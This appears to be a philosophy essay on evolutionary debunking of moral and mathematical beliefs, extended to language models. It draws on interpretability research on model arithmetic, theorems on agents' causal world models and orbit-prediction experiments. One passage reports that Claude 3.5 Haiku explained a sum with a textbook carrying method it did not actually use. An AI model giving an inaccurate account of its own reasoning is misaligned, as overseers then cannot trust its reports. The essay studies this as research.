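Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong objected in 2012 that the example is too narrow. A truth about lions can explain why someone escaped from lions, but believing that 1 + 1 = 2 also helped our ancestors with cliffs, berries and everything else they counted. Explaining this seems to require a truth as general as the belief. Clarke-Doane suggests several ways to provide that generality.

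One option is to use second-order logic, which lets us generalise over properties as well as things. For any properties F and G, if exactly one thing is F, exactly one thing is G and nothing is both, then exactly two things are F or G. This covers every case without mentioning numbers. But Clarke-Doane acknowledges that many philosophers find our knowledge of second-order logic as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic. Properties also seem to be abstract objects, so the debunker of arithmetic may only have replaced numbers with other puzzling objects.

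We could instead drop "for any properties" and treat the rest as a schema, a template with blanks where F and G were. Filling in the blanks with "lion on the left" and "lion on the right" gives the truth about lions, and similar descriptions of berries give a truth about berries. Each result belongs to first-order logic, so we avoid any commitment to properties. But a template is neither true nor false, so it cannot be the general truth we wanted. If we add that every way of filling in the blanks gives a true sentence, we are making a claim about infinitely many sentences. Nobody will ever write most of them down, and these unwritten sentences seem no less abstract than numbers.

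Mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, offers a more concrete alternative. We could replace talk of numbers with talk of the whole that the two lions make up and the parts it divides into. But standard mereology assumes that any two or more things make up a further thing, and some metaphysicians deny even that particles arranged in the shape of a rock make up a rock. A debunker of arithmetic who relied on this assumption would have to explain how we know it is true.

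It may be better to question whether there is a separate general fact to explain. Natural selection worked through a finite number of encounters with lions, cliffs and berries, and for each encounter there is a first-order truth about the things involved. Together, these truths explain every survival and every death, but they leave out the pattern the cases share. Joyce's claim that we have no idea how the belief could have been useful without being true therefore looks too strong. A more plausible claim is that the best explanation, the one that captures the pattern, uses arithmetic. This weaker claim belongs to the debate about whether mathematics is indispensable.

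Clarke-Doane's reply also leaves one difference between the cases. Our ancestor behind the bush survived because he was right about how many lions there were, and he could be right about that even if there are no numbers. Selection favoured the belief in an obligation to feed one's children because it led parents to feed them, and this explanation doesn't require the parents to have been right about anything like an obligation. A debunker can fairly use this difference to defend our ability to count, but it gives less support to the belief that there are numbers.

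### From implied truth to reliability

Clarke-Doane argues that even if Joyce is right that any explanation of our belief that 1 + 1 = 2 implies that 1 + 1 = 2, this would not rule out our being right about arithmetic by coincidence. The philosopher Mark Steiner held a view similar to Joyce's. He argued that some scientific theory could explain what causes us to believe the axioms of arithmetic, and that this theory, like all others, would contain those axioms.

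The argument is easiest to see with logic. A logical truth follows from any premises, because the premises can't be true while the logical truth is false. So every explanation implies every logical truth. Suppose a man believes a complicated logical truth because he read it in a fortune cookie. The explanation of his belief implies that the belief is true, but so does the explanation of why his car won't start, and he is right only by luck. Explaining why people are reliable about logic is not trivial, as it would be if the explanation only had to imply that their beliefs are true.

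Clarke-Doane thinks debunkers conflate the justificatory challenge with the reliability challenge. A well-confirmed theory that implies 1 + 1 = 2 may help with justification, but it does not help answer the reliability challenge.

Philosophers call the reliability challenge for mathematics the Benacerraf–Field problem. In 1973 Paul Benacerraf pointed out that if mathematics is about abstract objects, we need an account of how our minds are linked to those objects, and we don't have one. He assumed that knowing about something requires a causal relation to it. Most philosophers now reject that requirement, and Field's version of the problem doesn't depend on it. Field asks for any explanation, causal or not, of why our beliefs about mathematical objects tend to be correct, and he finds it hard to see how there could be one.

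Clarke-Doane reports Mark Colyvan's reply that Quine had already solved the problem, because we test our whole system of beliefs, including mathematics, against experience. This is a good reply about electrons, because they leave trails in cloud chambers, and so the experiments that justify our beliefs about them also put us in causal contact with them. Experiments don't give us this kind of contact with numbers. They may give us a reason to keep using a piece of mathematics, but Field objects that nobody has shown how such experiences could reliably indicate the facts about mathematical objects. Other philosophers try to remove the problem by adopting mathematical pluralism, which would make it hard for a coherent mathematical theory to be wrong.

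Benacerraf's original version of the problem is, if anything, more serious for mathematics than for morals. If lack of causal contact with its subject disqualified a belief, the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 would be among the first disqualified. Moral beliefs, as Clarke-Doane observes, are about people, actions and events, and we have plenty of causal contact with those. Even if we have none with goodness itself, we have none with redness itself either, and we don't conclude that nobody knows red is a colour.

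### How trained models add

Knowing what happens inside a trained model when it adds helps us apply these arguments to it. Researchers have studied this closely, mostly in models much smaller than today's best.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how small networks learn modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so that five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The network turns each number into a rotation and adds the rotations. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found signs of a similar method in three general-purpose language models. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

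The models represented each number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with several dials. The dials complete one turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. On the dial for 10, each unit is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. Adding these gives 432°, or one full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 7 + 5. On the dial for 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the same sum lands at 43.2°, the position of 12.

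To check that GPT-J used the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the first number changed. They then overwrote its activations for that number with the values the helix predicted for the original number. At the layer where this worked best, it raised the model's score for the original answer by 7.21 on average. Copying in the original activations raised the score by 8.34, while a polynomial approximation with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. So the helix captures most of the information the model uses to add. They could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, though they suspect it uses trigonometric identities.

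In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe how language models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models. In the smaller Llama model, they located a circuit (a subset of the network's parts) that accounted for 96% of its performance on arithmetic. About 200 neurons (small computing units) in each of the later layers did most of the computation, and each tended to respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responded because the answer lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of numbers in that range. Many such small increases combined to select 158. The researchers could classify 91% of the most important neurons under some rule of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems matching that rule fell from 95% by an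 average of 29 percentage points.

These accounts are more compatible than they seem. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 could be responding to a periodic feature that repeats every 10 numbers, and Nikankin's group treats periodic features as one part of a larger mechanism.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used a memorised table for single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It presumably learned this explanation from people's descriptions of sums, but learned its actual method through practice at prediction. The grounds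 a model states for a moral verdict may likewise differ from how it reached the verdict.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. It helped the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began publication around 1960. The answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the last digits being added are 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. They caution that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

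In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later found the same reuse in another model, Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of twelve months. They identified 28 neurons in one layer that help to add for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums alike. When they transferred the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Even when it got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, the model had often worked out the right sum, in this case 30, and then failed to convert it.

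None of this looks much like the column method that children learn. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for different digit positions, which is a little closer. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan (2026) trained a small model only on multiplication and found that it represented the carried digit explicitly when the format was suitable. Satariyan suggests that the training data of large models never forced them to carry systematically. So although a short general rule would save a model many parameters, we shouldn't assume that training finds the rule we would have chosen.

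### Numbers, or regularities in text and objects?

Clarke-Doane's reply to Joyce works even better for a model than for our ancestors, because a model doesn't have to keep track of predators to survive. Training rewards the model for predicting whatever people wrote after "36 + 59 =", so we can explain why its addition circuit developed by citing facts about text and about how training adjusts parameters, without assuming that 36 + 59 is 95.

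In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in many kinds of language model. The same patterns appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people like round numbers. So a pattern that looks like a grasp of arithmetic might only reflect which numbers people tend to write.

Fu's group therefore tested whether a probe could read a number's last digit from the model's representation of it, scoring the probe on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The probe scored 85 on a transformer, the standard design for language models, but was at chance on an older type of network that showed the same repeating patterns. The researchers then trained another transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies. The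 patterns survived, but the probe fell to chance. The structure the probe relied on had come from the words and other numbers that people write near each number. In separate experiments, models also acquired this structure when trained to add numbers long enough to span several tokens.

These regularities in the text have causes, many of which involve objects. *Polymer*'s volume numbers rise in step with the years because its publisher issued about one volume a year. We could explain each such case as Clarke-Doane explains the lions, using a logical truth about volumes instead of one about predators.

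An advocate of Joyce's view could point out that the researchers' explanations use numbers throughout, such as angles and sums. But the explanation of a model's moral concepts also uses numbers, such as averages and cosines. Steiner's observation that every scientific theory contains arithmetic applies to both explanations. It may give us a reason to believe in arithmetic, but it cannot explain why a model is good at sums in particular.

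The objection from generality is more serious here than it was for the lions. One small group of neurons helps Llama with months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, and the natural explanation is that all four involve addition. A separate truth about each case would not explain why they share neurons. The first-order versions would also be extremely long. Stating that there are exactly 95 things without using numbers takes 95 variables and 4,465 clauses, each saying that two of the things are different. Nobody could learn from 10,000 such sentences why the circuit works, while the explanation with dials is easy to follow. Arithmetic clearly makes the explanation better, but defenders and critics of the indispensability argument dispute whether this is a reason to think that arithmetic is literally true.

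Even if explaining a belief in arithmetic does require arithmetic to be true, the reliability challenge remains. Studies of circuits explain why a model's answers tend to match the results of counting. People wrote down sums that mostly agreed with those results, training produced rotations and lookup tables that fit the sums, and rotations combine as quantities do. So it's no coincidence that the model is often right about how many boxes there are when someone adds 36 boxes to 59, even if that sum was not in its training text. But this does not explain why the model's answers should match facts about abstract objects. Explaining that match is the Benacerraf–Field problem, and it is as hard for a model's beliefs as for a mathematician's.

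If researchers one day understood a model's concept of wrongness equally well, they could explain why its verdicts match what people condemn. That wouldn't explain why the verdicts match the moral facts, unless those facts consist in natural features of acts. To that extent the parity claim holds, since in both subjects the explanation leaves out the facts that the realist believes in. But an accountant who uses a model to add up boxes doesn't care whether abstract numbers exist as long as the count is right, while someone who asks a model whether it would be wrong to break a promise usually wants to know more than whether other people would disapprove.

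## When accurate prediction requires a correct model of causes

Street exempts beliefs about fires and predators from her debunking argument, but not every belief about the physical world. Most animals would gain nothing from detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves, and the organ needed to detect them would use energy to grow and run. Selection favours true beliefs only about things that affect the animal, and only when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

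Street's remark about cliffs helps show why moral judgments differ from empirical beliefs. A creature that treated danger to its life as a reason in favor of an action would run off cliffs and leave few descendants. The cliff makes it useful both to believe that there is a cliff ahead and to judge that one should stay back from the edge. But the belief helps only if the cliff is there, while the judgment would keep the creature alive even if nothing were really a reason for anything.

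Some realists dispute this. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. The case for tracking physical causes, however, no longer rests on examples alone, because two theorems about artificial agents make a version of it precise.

### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked whether an agent that copes well with many changes to its environment must have learned what causes what. Their example is a doctor who must make good decisions without trial and error after moving to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment.

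They represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network. This is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, for example by fixing its value, and leaves the other mechanisms alone. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a score $U$. Its regret is the difference between the best achievable average score and its own:

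$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{best policy}] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{agent's policy}].$$

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score. This is true of a forecaster but not of someone steering a ship.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, so no single policy is best everywhere.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred and, without retraining, keeps its regret below some bound. It has to do this for every local intervention (one that changes a variable without regard to the values of the others) and for every random mixture of them.

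Given these assumptions, Richens and Everitt prove that one can reconstruct the arrows and probabilities for every variable that influences the score from the agent's decisions. If the agent has no regret, the reconstruction is exact. If it has a little, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the reconstruction may miss the weakest arrows. The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as one in which a variable changes another's spread but not its average, so the best decision stays the same. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low.

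### Two predictors and a warning light

An example with only two variables shows why causal direction matters. Suppose that 20% of the machines in a factory have a fault, and that a warning light is on for 90% of the machines with a fault and 10% of those without one. The fault causes the light to come on. An agent looks at the light and guesses whether the machine is faulty, scoring 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

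Let $y$ stand for the state of the machine and $x$ for the state of the light. One predictor has the causal direction right, and stores how common faults are and how the light responds to them. Another has it backwards, and stores how often the light is on and how the machine responds to it. But

$$P(y)\,P(x \mid y) = P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x),$$

so the two predictors assign the same probability to every observation. Their loss is identical however many machines they see. Both calculate that a machine with its light on is faulty with probability $0.18/0.26 \approx 0.69$, and that one with its light off is faulty with probability $0.02/0.74 \approx 0.03$. Both guess "faulty" exactly when the light is on.

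Now an electrician wires every light to stay on, and both predictors are told. The predictor with the correct causal direction ignores the lights and predicts "sound" every time, because only 20% of machines are faulty. The other treats the lights as a cause of faults, so it gives every machine a 69% chance of being faulty and predicts "faulty" every time.

| Causal direction in the predictor | Correct guesses, normal conditions | Correct guesses, lights wired on |
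|---|---|---|
| Fault causes light (correct) | 90% | 80% |
| Light causes fault (reversed) | 90% | 20% |

The reversed predictor now has a regret of 0.6, although nothing in the original records could have exposed its mistake.

The same factory illustrates how the proof works. With the lights wired on, suppose a saboteur also breaks each machine with a known probability $q$. Let $p$ be the probability of a fault with the lights wired on and no saboteur. The probability of a fault is then $q + (1-q)p$, and the best guess switches from "sound" to "faulty" when this reaches one half. So if we see where a good agent switches, we can solve for $p$:

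$$p = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - q}{1 - q}.$$

If an agent switches at $q = 0.375$, we can infer that $p = 0.2$. We then repeat the test with every light wired off. If the agent switches at 0.375 again, its decisions imply that the lights have no effect on the machines. The reversed predictor would guess "faulty" from the start with the lights on and switch at about 0.49 with them off. Richens and Everitt use such switching points to recover the arrows and probabilities of much larger networks.

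### Pursuing many goals

The sequel, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), considers agents that face many goals in one environment, instead of one goal in many environments. The agent sees the full state of its environment and acts to change it. There are finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, so $\delta$ is now a failure rate.

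They prove that anyone who knows such an agent's policy can estimate each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 for an agent that can handle goals with 51 subgoals, and about 0.05 for one that can handle 201. The proof uses an algorithm that repeatedly gives the agent a choice between two goals it cannot both achieve. Because the agent is competent, its choice indicates which goal it is more likely to achieve, and the algorithm uses many of these choices to estimate the probabilities. The method also worked in a simulated environment with 20 states, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents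 that see only part of the state.

The sequel also contains two negative results. Nobody can extract information about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that pursues only the immediate outcome, because such an agent can be optimal without having learned them. And an agent can achieve its goals without knowing the causal direction between two variables that change at the same time. It would need to know how the fault and the light respond to its actions, but not which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't settle what an agent knows about its environment in any deeper sense.

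### Models that only read about interventions

Neither theorem applies to pre-training on a fixed body of text. Nobody rewires the lights while a model is learning to predict factory logs, and the model takes no actions whose results could contradict its predictions. If the logs record only ordinary days, a model can achieve the same next-token loss with either causal direction. The result about short-sighted agents doesn't carry over directly either. A language model outputs probabilities, which makes it a model of its text, but it could predict which words follow which without modeling the machines they describe.

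However, people often write about interventions. Mechanics report that they disconnected a light and the machine still failed, and doctors publish the results of trials. If the logs included the day the electrician came, the reversed predictor would have a higher loss on that day's entries. Richens and Everitt similarly note that observations from an altered environment can in principle reveal a causal arrow that ordinary records leave undetermined. Developers also train some models to act, for example by writing and running code. This comes closer to the theorems' conditions, but those include low regret under every local intervention, which is a very demanding standard.

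Researchers disagree about whether language models learn causal relations from text or only repeat what people have written about them. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models only repeat it. They describe a kind of causal model whose variables encode causal facts about other causal models. For example, if one model has smoking and cancer as variables, a variable in this second kind of model could encode the fact that smoking causes cancer. Such facts appear in text, where they correlate with one another. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is using these correlations to recite knowledge already in its training text. In their experiments, the language models of the time were weak even at reciting this knowledge.

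Others were more optimistic. Richens and Everitt mention that by 2023 large models had achieved the best accuracy yet on causal reasoning benchmarks, though researchers disputed how. They also cite an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers edited this representation, the model's predictions changed to suit the new position, even when that position could not have come from its training games. Training on a fixed record had produced a model that responded to interventions much as a causal model would.

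Even if the parrot hypothesis is true, a model's causal statements can be reliable. If epidemiologists discovered that smoking causes cancer, a model that repeats their conclusion is right for a reason, as an encyclopedia is. It will be unreliable mainly about cases that nobody has written about. The debunker can use this to distinguish people who wrote about causes from people who wrote about morality. People who wrote about fires, drugs and engines had intervened on them and had suffered when they got the causes wrong, so their beliefs roughly met the theorems' conditions. The debunker can then ask whether people who wrote about right and wrong suffered in a similar way when they got the moral facts wrong.

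### Predicting orbits without Newton

That distinction concerns the writers and does not make every physical concept in a trained model trustworthy. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that predicts well without learning the law behind its data. They chose planetary motion because its history separates the two achievements. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else:

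$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next token. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

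To test whether the model had learned anything like Newton's force, they trained it a little further on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system. A model that already represented masses and distances should have been able to predict the rest, but this model's predictions were poor. They repeated the test with the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. Then they ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the model's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it returned five different formulas. One was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Another was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance.

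A control experiment makes it unlikely that the test was too hard. The researchers gave a basic nearest-neighbour predictor the same examples along with the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. They also retrained the transformer on systems of two bodies with similar masses, but the search still found an incorrect law, $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$.

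Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five orbits, they gave each model 450 positions and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked it to estimate the force at the rest. Most of the estimates were poor. But the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and newer models have since replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence about today's language models.

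The group's experiments with Othello suggest what such models learn instead. After further training to output the current board, a model often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept the distinctions that matter for predicting the next move and blurred the others. This partial knowledge was still useful, since earlier training on game records raised a transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more tiles from 75% to 96%.

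### Getting Newton's force out of a transformer

A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), recovered a representation of the force by changing the training. A transformer initially treats neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols, and the original model had only partly learned which of its 7,000 bins were close together. In its internal map, a circular orbit became four blurry clouds. A model that can't recover distances can hardly calculate a force that depends on them, so the follow-up gave its models the coordinates as continuous numbers. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the training inputs taught the models to correct these errors.

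Finally, Liu and colleagues varied the number of past positions given to a model. They fitted linear probes to estimate the ellipse's dimensions and the force from the models' activations. For models given 100 past positions, the probes scored about 0.998 out of 1 for the ellipse's dimensions but only about 0.9 for the force. For models given just two, the scores were about 0.9 for the dimensions and 0.999 for the force.

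Newton's laws explain why two positions make such a difference. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) + \vec a(t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\vec a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A model that sees only the last two positions has everything it needs except $\vec a$, so it has to work out something equivalent to the force. A model that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

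The models that saw more positions also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. The more accurate models therefore learned Kepler's description, and the researchers obtained Newton's by withholding information. They limited the other models to two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs two. Their simulated suns all had the same mass, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would learn how the force depends on mass.

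Liu concludes in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that "world models are not unique". People can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and when a model has only one task, many different internal theories may work equally well. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, since fitting ellipses does not help predict chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both. This fits the theorem about changed environments, in which the agent needs a correct causal model because it has to do well under a very wide range of conditions, whereas predicting undisturbed orbits involves only one.

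Other researchers have supplied the physics more directly. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along its orbit, as well as the next token. The model's orbit forecasts improved, although it didn't use the extra output to make them. Another model received two images of a pendulum and predicted the next 400 steps. Using learned equations of mechanics reduced its typical error in the angle from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. But the group found that a better internal estimate of a physical quantity did not always improve long-run forecasts. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network with his laws of motion built in. In all these cases, people who already knew the physics chose the constraint or calculated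 the extra training data.

So the debunker is right that some kinds of training force an agent to track causes, but training to predict a fixed record does not reliably do so. If we trust a language model's concept of gravity, we must do so partly for other reasons, such as measurements that agree with its answers.

### What a moral version of the theorem would need

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only variables that influence the agent's score, so a moral version would need a task in which moral facts influence the score. In next-token training, the loss depends on what people wrote. If non-naturalist realists are right that moral facts cause nothing, an act's wrongness does not affect that text. An agent could then have zero regret under every possible intervention without representing wrongness.

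Training a model on human approval would not help, because it rewards the model for matching its raters' opinions, whether or not those opinions are morally correct. If the raters came to approve of cruelty, the highest-scoring policy would change, although on any realist view cruelty would be as wrong as before. A moral error raises the loss only when it is also an error about what the raters think.

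The electrician separated the two causal directions in the factory by changing the lights and leaving the faults alone. A similar test for wrongness would change whether an act is wrong without changing its natural features, such as the pain it causes. But nobody could run this test if, as Leng holds, moral differences require natural ones. We can make an act crueller, but then an agent that represents only the cruelty will predict just as well as one that also represents the wrongness.

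Arithmetic faces the same difficulty. Nobody can intervene to make 7 + 5 equal 13, and, as with the two lions, an agent that adds badly would lose points because of the objects it miscounted. The theorems therefore support treating physical causes differently from both moral and arithmetical facts. A debunker who wants to debunk a model's moral concepts but not its arithmetical ones will need a different argument.

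Realists who think moral facts are natural facts have better prospects, as Street acknowledges. Suppose that wrongness consists in causing needless suffering, and that an agent runs a hospital and receives a score based on how much its patients actually suffer over the following years. Mistakes about what causes suffering would lower the score, whatever anyone's moral opinions. If the agent kept scoring well through enough changes to the hospital, a suitable extension of the theorem would imply it had an accurate causal model of suffering.

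Street asks naturalists which natural fact constitutes a given moral fact, such as the fact that one should care for one's children, and why perceiving it would have helped our ancestors. In the hospital agent's case, the second question has an answer, because being right about suffering improves the agent's score. The first question remains unanswered, because the agent would earn the same score whether wrongness consisted in causing needless suffering or in something else.

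## Whether the beliefs could easily have been false

The agent running the hospital would act the same way whatever wrongness consisted in, and debunkers often make a similar claim about people. Clarke-Doane quotes Michael Ruse, who in 1986 imagined two worlds that are identical except that only one has an objective morality. Ruse thought that people in both would think and act the same way. In *Debunking Arguments in Parallel*, Baker-Hytch turns this thought into an argument with two premises: humans would have evolved the same dispositions to form moral beliefs even if the moral facts had been completely different, and a belief is not knowledge if the person would still have held it had it been false. The version for models replaces evolution with training.

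Charles Darwin had written that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty" to kill their brothers. Epistemologists have one test for cases like Ruse's, in which the moral facts change and people's beliefs stay the same, and another for cases like Darwin's, in which the beliefs change and the facts, if there are any, stay the same.

### Sensitivity and safety

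A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false, and safe if it could not easily have been false. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, make both definitions relative to the method that produced the belief. Let $M$ mean that a person uses a certain method, and $B_M\,p$ that the person believes $p$ by that method. The belief that $p$ is sensitive if

$$(\neg p \wedge M)\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\;\neg B_M\,p,$$

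where the arrow with a box means "if the first were the case, the second would be". On the standard account, such a conditional is true if the second part holds in the closest possible worlds where the first part does.

For safety, let $N$ be the set of worlds that could easily have been actual, and $S_p$ the set of claims similar enough to $p$, including $p$ itself. The belief is safe if

$$\text{for every } w \in N \text{ and } q \in S_p:\quad \text{if } B_M\,q \text{ at } w, \text{ then } q \text{ is true at } w.$$

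An example from Robert Nozick shows why the method used to form a belief matters. A grandmother looks at her visiting grandson and judges that he is well. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him at home and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed it. But she would then have relied on their word. She actually judged by looking at him, and by looking she would have noticed that he was ill.

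The reference to similar claims matters for necessary truths. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine someone whose rules for working out tips are generally wrong but happen to give $2.00 as 20% of $9.98. That answer could not have been false (after rounding), yet it is unsafe because the same rules could easily have produced a false answer for the next bill. Similarly, the language model GPT-J got 80.5% of its two-number sums right, so even its correct answers are unsafe if we count its other sums as similar.

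### Necessary truths and inevitable beliefs

Clarke-Doane's defence of moral beliefs depends on a distinction between two kinds. An explanatorily basic belief is about the conditions under which a moral property applies. It has the form

$$\Box\,\forall x\,(Fx \to Wx),$$

which means that, necessarily, anything with the natural features $F$ is wrong. The belief that hurting animals for fun is wrong is an example. A particular verdict, such as the belief that the hoodlums who burned the cat acted wrongly, is about something that might not have happened.

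Our moral verdicts about particular acts are sensitive, meaning that we would not have held them if they had been false. Nicholas Sturgeon's reason is that if an act we judge wrong had not been wrong, it would have been a different sort of act, and we would have judged it differently. Clarke-Doane adds that this holds even if the basic moral truths could have been different. Suppose we judge that some hoodlums did wrong by burning a cat. A world in which they leave the cat alone is much closer to ours than a world in which burning cats is not wrong.

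Basic moral beliefs pass the test in a less satisfying way. Most realists, and many debunkers, accept that any basic moral truths are necessary. So if hurting animals for fun is wrong, there is no possible world in which it is permissible, and the conditional in the definition has an impossible first part. On the standard account this makes the conditional trivially true, so the belief counts as sensitive.

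A belief is unsafe if it could easily have been false, either because the facts could easily have been different or because we could easily have believed something else. Basic moral truths are necessary, so those facts could not have been different. Debunkers themselves often argue that natural selection made some of our moral beliefs all but inevitable, which is a reason to think we could not easily have believed otherwise. So if our core moral beliefs are true, they could not easily have been false.

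Clarke-Doane applies the same reasoning to the charge that our being right would be an improbable coincidence. If $p$ is a necessary truth, its objective probability is 1. If evolution made the belief in $p$ nearly inevitable, then $P(Bp) \approx 1$, and therefore

$$P(p \wedge Bp) \approx 1.$$

A debunker could say that the relevant probability is epistemic, meaning how likely the beliefs are given our evidence. But the two sides are disputing whether our evidence supports the beliefs.

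The argument covers only the core beliefs that selection would have made inevitable, and Clarke-Doane does not insist that even those were inevitable. Debunkers usually start from the premise that we can explain our moral beliefs without assuming their truth. That premise gives us no reason to think we could easily have had different moral beliefs. A history of moral belief full of accidents might give us such a reason.

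Trivial sensitivity also does little to support a belief. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, describe Lois, who has a powerful intuition that Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true. She then learns that a hypnotist gave her the intuition after tossing a coin to decide whether she would believe the conjecture or its opposite. Lois could reason that if the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, which makes her belief sensitive. She should still give the belief up. It is defective at least partly because it is unsafe, since the coin could easily have landed the other way.

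### Imagining different moral truths

Many debunkers deny that the necessity of basic moral truths settles whether our moral beliefs could easily have been false. Street holds that our concepts alone don't rule out any answer to what we have reason to do. We can understand the claim that only one's own pleasure matters, even if it is necessarily false. On this view, we should ask what people would have believed in any world we can intelligibly imagine, whether or not it is possible. If the basic moral truths had been different in such a world, evolution would still have given us the same moral beliefs.

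Clarke-Doane replies that beliefs nobody wants to debunk also fail this test. Some metaphysicians argue that particles arranged in the shape of a rock do not make up a rock. Their view is probably false, perhaps necessarily so, but we can understand it. If it had been true, the particles would have looked and felt the same to us, and we would still have believed in rocks. Mathematical beliefs fail the test too. Field remarks that we would have had the same mathematical beliefs even if the mathematical truths had been different, and he thinks this is what makes the worry about mathematics pressing.

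Topey (2021) defends using a wider range of possibilities, on the grounds that the reliability challenge concerns epistemic possibility, or what might be so for all we know. On this view, the necessity of a truth does not answer the challenge. This makes the challenge harder to dismiss, for mathematics as much as for morality.

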